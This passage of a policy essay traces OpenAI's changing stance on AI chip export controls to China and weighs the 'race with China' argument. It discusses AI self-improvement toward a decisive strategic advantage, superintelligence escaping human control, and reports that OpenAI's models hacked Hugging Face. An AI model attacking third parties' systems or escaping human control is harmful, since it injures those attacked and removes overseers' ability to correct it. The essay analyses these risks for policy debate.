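In August, a week after Trump confirmed the 15% deal, Altman told reporters from CNBC and other outlets that his instinct was that export controls don't work. He said China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them. He did not call for sales to China, but his doubts that the controls would work were hard to reconcile with the advice OpenAI had given five months earlier.

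On 27 October Lehane (2025) sent the White House's science office a letter that also used competition with China as its main argument. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He called this difference the "electron gap" and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. His four main recommendations, none of which dealt with chip sales to China, covered manufacturing, energy regulation, worker training, and national security, including the government's own use of AI.

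American companies have advanced chips but say they need more electricity. China has plenty of electricity but too few of these chips, so if Lehane's figures show what he thought they did, selling China advanced chips would remove its main disadvantage. That would make his letter a natural place to object to such sales.

Stan reports that OpenAI also asked the White House that October, probably in the same letter, to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. Export rules can cover technical information as well as goods, so they can hinder a company's work with testers abroad. The request doesn't conflict with a ban on selling chips to China.

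In May 2026, hours before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Lehane said that OpenAI would support a global body to govern AI, led by the United States and with China as a member. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "transcends" traditional trade issues to some degree. Altman had already proposed dialogue with China in his 2024 op-ed, but the emphasis had now moved a long way from "strict export controls" towards cooperation.

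In June OpenAI proposed a federal framework for AI whose only line on the subject was a call to "strengthen export controls". It did not name China. OpenAI never officially dropped its support for controls, but such a general line doesn't commit it to any particular bill.

### The chip measures in the defense bill

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach measures that might fail alone. In 2025 the Senate attached the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before a chipmaker could export them to China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, led an effort to remove the act, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the White House's legislative office was helping him. Congress left the measure out of the final bill.

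Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026 with a larger set of bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several in April with bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). By July, senior senators planned to add three of the bills to the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an article from Senator Jim Banks's office. Banks, a Republican, was leading the effort with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. In its letter, FDD Action asked for those three bills and two more.

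| Measure | What it would do | Among the three planned for the Senate bill in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a say over AI chip exports to China and other "countries of concern", and ban sales of the most advanced chips to them for 18 months | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their AI chips abroad, to catch smuggling | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China | Yes |
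| Remote access bill (H.R. 2683) | Limit Chinese companies' use of American chips through the cloud | No |
| Distillation bill (H.R. 8283) | Penalise foreign developers who copy American models by querying them on a large scale | No |

The AI Overwatch Act is the most direct challenge to Trump, because he has treated chip sales as his to negotiate. The MATCH Act best fits the evidence on Huawei. FDD Action explains in its letter that China can't get the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, but still has an older kind that lets Huawei make usable chips.

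The Chip Security Act is a response to smuggling. David Feith, a former official who also signed the letter, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of advanced American AI technology had gotten past export controls (Feith, 2026).

In July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the whole defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The chip measures were still in a proposed amendment in mid-November, and The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before going ahead. Congress had not yet passed the measures.

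### Why OpenAI went quiet, and what changed in November

On 20 October 2026 Politico, citing congressional aides and lobbyists, reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China. Supporters of the chip bills had counted on OpenAI's help in the weeks between the November elections and the new Congress. One aide said that OpenAI officials "were with us on this" but that their position was now "a bit more fuzzy".

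Stan, who summarised the report for The Next Web, points to OpenAI's ties with Nvidia as one explanation. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August, Nvidia became the only chip supplier for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. These deals give OpenAI good reason not to lobby against Nvidia.

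The other explanation is Trump's closeness to Huang. "They got the message," one lobbyist told Politico, adding that there was no appetite to challenge the president. Both explanations come from people outside OpenAI, some of whom were annoyed not to have its support. Altman's own doubts that controls work might well have led OpenAI to stop asking for them, which would be a more innocent explanation. He voiced those doubts six months before Nvidia completed its investment.

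OpenAI has commercial reasons to support the bills as well as to oppose them. It always needs more chips, and every advanced chip that Nvidia sells to China is one that an American customer can't buy. It also competes with Chinese developers.

Anthropic backs several of the chip bills, and in September 2026 it quit a major technology trade group that was trying to soften them. Yet Anthropic and Nvidia had announced in November 2025 that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so taking Nvidia's money doesn't force an AI company to keep quiet about chip controls. But Anthropic also trains on chips from Google and Amazon, so it depends on Nvidia less than OpenAI does. It also had less goodwill to lose in the White House, because Trump had already told agencies to stop using its products.

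OpenAI soon broke its silence. Seyfferth (2026) writes in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, an article on the German site Dr. Web, that by 12 November Bloomberg was reporting OpenAI's support for the push in Congress against China's access to AI chips. The burden on OpenAI depends on the bill. The MATCH Act would place almost none on it, the Chip Security Act would mean tracking chips in places like Abu Dhabi, and supporting the AI Overwatch Act could put it in open conflict with the president.

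Huang resigned on the same day. He had admitted to an affair, and press reports said the US government suspected the other person, an executive at an Nvidia customer, of spying for China. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes demands for an investigation from leaders of both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called Huang "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls" and said the affair cast a new light on the debate. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Huang returned to his job after 11 days and then faced questions in Congress.

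The political explanation fits the timing better. Nvidia still owned its stake in OpenAI in November and still supplied its chips, so the investment alone can't account for both the silence and the change three weeks later. But by then the elections were over, Nvidia's chief executive was in trouble, and Republican leaders were criticising a company that Trump had favoured, so supporting the bills had become much safer politically. OpenAI may have made its decision before the scandal broke, and it may have changed its mind about whether controls work. Still, it looks more like a company that backs controls when the political risk is low than one that considers them essential to democracy.

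### Distillation

OpenAI has been more consistent about keeping its models from Chinese developers. It complains mainly about distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's model gains some of the original's abilities without access to its weights, and at a much lower cost than developing those abilities from scratch.

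In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. In February 2026 it told the House committee on China that people linked to DeepSeek were getting around its access restrictions by using intermediaries to hide the source of their requests, Reuters reported.

Chip controls don't stop distillation and may encourage it, because a lab that is short of chips has more to gain from copying. They do limit how the lab can use the copy, since it still needs chips to train it and serve it to users. FDD Action's letter treats distillation as a form of theft and asks for sanctions that would outweigh the gains. Enforcing them would be difficult, because each question the lab sends can look like an ordinary customer's, and only the volume and pattern of the questions reveal the copying.

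OpenAI's moral complaint about distillation is that a competitor is profiting from work it didn't pay for. Critics can fairly point out that many authors make the same complaint about OpenAI, which trained its models on other people's work and asked Washington in 2025 to protect its right to keep doing so. The cases differ legally, because a developer that distills ChatGPT breaks a contract it accepted, while OpenAI never had a contract with the authors whose books it used.

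Distillation is also an easier subject for OpenAI than chips. A crackdown on it would protect OpenAI's products at no cost to Nvidia and would not require Trump to give up any sales.

OpenAI also responded to Chinese open-weight models by releasing two of its own in August 2025. Altman told CNBC that competition from China was one of the reasons, and he worried that the world would otherwise build mostly on Chinese models. The release is again meant to promote American AI, but OpenAI can't keep these models from China, because Chinese labs can download them as easily as American ones.

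## The argument from a race with China, and its critics

OpenAI's advice on chips has changed several times since 2024, but the reason behind it has mostly stayed the same: the United States is in a race with China and has to win. OpenAI has never set this argument out step by step. Pieced together from Altman's op-ed and Lehane's proposals, it has five premises:

1. Either the United States and its allies will lead in AI or authoritarian states will, and there is no other possible outcome.
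2. A lead in AI gives lasting power.
3. China's government is racing for the same goal.
4. A lead held by American companies serves democracy.
5. The policies OpenAI requests protect that lead.

All five have to be at least roughly true. For instance, a lead that disappears within a year isn't worth much sacrifice, and neither is a lasting lead held by the wrong people.

### Only two outcomes

Washington and Beijing could also reach an agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay "under human control". Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

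OpenAI encouraged the talks. Two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council, it proposed shared international standards for classifying, tracking and reporting AI incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, called communication between the US and China a "starting place", according to Capelouto (2026) in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. As Roytburg points out, this statement undercuts the industry's usual claim that it can't escape the race.

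The two governments could have reason to make a larger agreement even if they don't trust each other's motives. If superintelligence might escape human control, both would lose by building it too early, no matter which built it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could therefore lead countries to a moratorium.

The reply is that a first dialogue is far from a moratorium. Experts thought a sweeping deal unlikely before Xi's visit (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*), and Trump told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Even some supporters of cooperation doubt a ban would last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

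OpenAI can also say that it wants cooperation only under American leadership. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the company's September proposal in those terms. But that condition only specifies who leads and doesn't rule out negotiated limits.

### A lead that lasts

Why would being ahead in AI matter more than being ahead in, say, cars? Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning of what they call the "dominance doctrine":

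- AI systems become able to do AI research themselves.
- Progress then depends mainly on how good a lab's AI already is, so the leader improves fastest and the gap keeps growing.
- The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks.
- Eventually it can disarm its rivals cheaply and stop them from catching up. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage.

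Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

The United States seems to have a lead of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both figures cover only publicly available models. The leading American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released, so the gap between the labs themselves may be wider.

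Whether a few months matter depends on how close superintelligence is. The Brookings essay that defended looser chip controls assumed it was not close, because in February 2026 progress seemed to have "hit a wall". That assumption now looks much less secure, although the essay's argument would still hold if superintelligence were not close. By the summer, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI agents to program new AI is arguably the start of the feedback loop predicted in the doctrine.

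Even if superintelligence is close, the leader may not have it alone for long. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese labs could probably follow closely. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Spies could shorten the gap further. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could easily disarm a nuclear power, because the defender could take countermeasures.

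China might also believe the doctrine, and if it thought an American lab was about to gain a permanent advantage, it would have a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think visible signs that an AI was rapidly improving itself could change that.

A more modest version of the premise is easier to defend. American AI brings in money and gives Washington influence over countries that depend on it, as Altman told the Senate, even if Chinese models are only three months behind. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition is real and questions whether it has a single finish line. But ordinary commercial and diplomatic advantages justify only ordinary policies, not accepting serious risks to finish first.

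### What China's government wants

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to The New Yorker. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* includes the episode in its history of the argument.

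Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made the best-known critique in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes the claim that China is already racing for lasting dominance. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

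Transformer gives evidence for his view. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state project would need to pool the country's computing power, and Beijing has not done so. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

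There is also evidence of a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs with so few advanced chips. The bet might make more sense if they had more. Published plans also can't rule out a secret programme.

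On balance, the public evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. China is competing hard in AI, but its government doesn't appear to be organising a sprint to superintelligence. OpenAI could reply that Beijing's intentions matter less than what Chinese labs can do, since a country three months behind could join a race quickly. That is a good reason to watch China closely, but it doesn't show that the race has begun.

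American talk of a race could also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to compete for superintelligence if it believes the United States is doing so. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

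### Who would hold the lead

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues share that fear but point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower foreign armies, it might also let that owner overpower courts, legislatures and voters at home. They credit the point to Katzke and Futerman, who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

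This puts two of OpenAI's premises in tension, because the more lasting power a lead in AI gives, the more American democracy would depend on the restraint of the few people who hold that power.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a related complaint to the Security Council, saying that control by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue is not neutral, since his business depends on open models, but the example still counts against the idea that American control makes everyone safer.

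OpenAI can give the same answer here as it can to the complaint that nobody voted for AI. Americans can restrain AI companies through elections and courts, and Chinese citizens have no comparable power. That seems right for AI roughly like today's. It's less reassuring if AI becomes powerful enough to make those checks ineffective, or if the companies gain too much influence over the institutions meant to control them.

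OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025. According to Transformer, it has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Lehane seems to accept at least the general worry, since he warns in a November 2026 memo against leaving control of AI "in the hands of a self-appointed elite". An American lead can serve democracy only if elected governments can restrain the companies that hold it.

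### Requests made in the name of the race

OpenAI has used competition with China to support many policy requests. Its March 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cites it in every policy proposal. The proposals included a right to train on copyrighted works, relief from state laws, faster construction of data centres and more use of AI by government. In October 2025 OpenAI used the same argument to support a national target for new power capacity.

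Lehane applied this argument to an election a year later. His memo imagines Democratic candidates raising their hands for a moratorium on data centres at an early event of the 2028 campaign. Six months later, he writes, the United States could lose its lead to China for lack of computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, quotes him comparing this to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. He adds that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that data centres raise household electricity bills. Even if they did, voters can see from their own bills what they pay for electricity.

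Critics think the argument would justify too much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "deregulation sacrifice" in which both American parties judge AI rules by whether they might slow the country in its competition with China. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, reports criticism that this framing serves the commercial interests of technology companies and defence contractors. Companies other than OpenAI also benefit. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones, and opponents of a California safety bill said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI."

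A company can have a selfish reason for a request and still be right about it, so it's better to take the requests separately.

OpenAI's case is strongest on electricity and data centres, because labs can't train or run large models without them. By Lehane's figures, China added more than eight times as much power capacity as the United States in 2024. A national moratorium on data centres would very plausibly slow American labs. But the argument doesn't show that every site is necessary or that local residents should pay for them.

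In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite OpenAI's copyright request as an example of using the race to resist regulation. OpenAI says Chinese labs will train on works that American labs can't use. Losing that data would be a handicap, but Congress could instead make AI companies pay to license it, which well-funded companies might be able to afford.

Following many different state AI laws takes time and money, which is a reasonable argument for a single national law. It's a weak argument about China, because a state can apply the same rules to a Chinese company that sells there. OpenAI has also undermined the argument about China. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory evaluations before companies deploy new models, independent assessment and incident reporting, and it backed four California bills as a possible basis for national rules. Stanciuc (2026)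 observes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Still, OpenAI presumably wouldn't ask for binding rules if it thought they would give China the lead.

### Racing and precautions

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI itself warned of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

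The clause has no nationality requirement, so in principle a careful Chinese lab could qualify. But it's hard to see how one could if OpenAI regards AI built under the Chinese Communist Party as authoritarian by definition.

The safety objection to racing is that precautions take time and money, and a lab that skips them may finish first. Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argued that with a "healthy lead" the United States could "cash in" part of it by slowing down for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would want to do this, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

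*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

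A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning is therefore worth at most about *s* − Δ to it, where *s* is the leader's safety. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to cut its precautions and overtake as long as

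*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Both sides can use this result. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety, which is Aschenbrenner's point. But if the lead stays at 0.2, halving the enmity also doubles the leader's safety, which supports the critics of race framing. A policy can easily change both the lead and the enmity. If chip controls and hostile language widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. To make the world safer, such a policy has to increase the lead by a larger proportion than it increases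 enmity.

The lead in the formula is also the gap to the nearest rival, in any country. The top American lab's nearest rival is currently another American lab, so slowing China would give it no more room for caution. Reducing the number of teams would help more. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk in the model is 92% with five teams and 83% with two. The promise in OpenAI's charter to join a leading project would have reduced both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

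The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a lead of 0.2 or an enmity of 0.5 in the real world. The model also assumes that the race has a single winner, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that any added safety reduces speed by an equal amount. But some safety work makes a product more useful.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. That case may matter in practice. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

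The model also assumes the leader will use its whole lead for safety, since the leader gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company might use the lead to release a product sooner.
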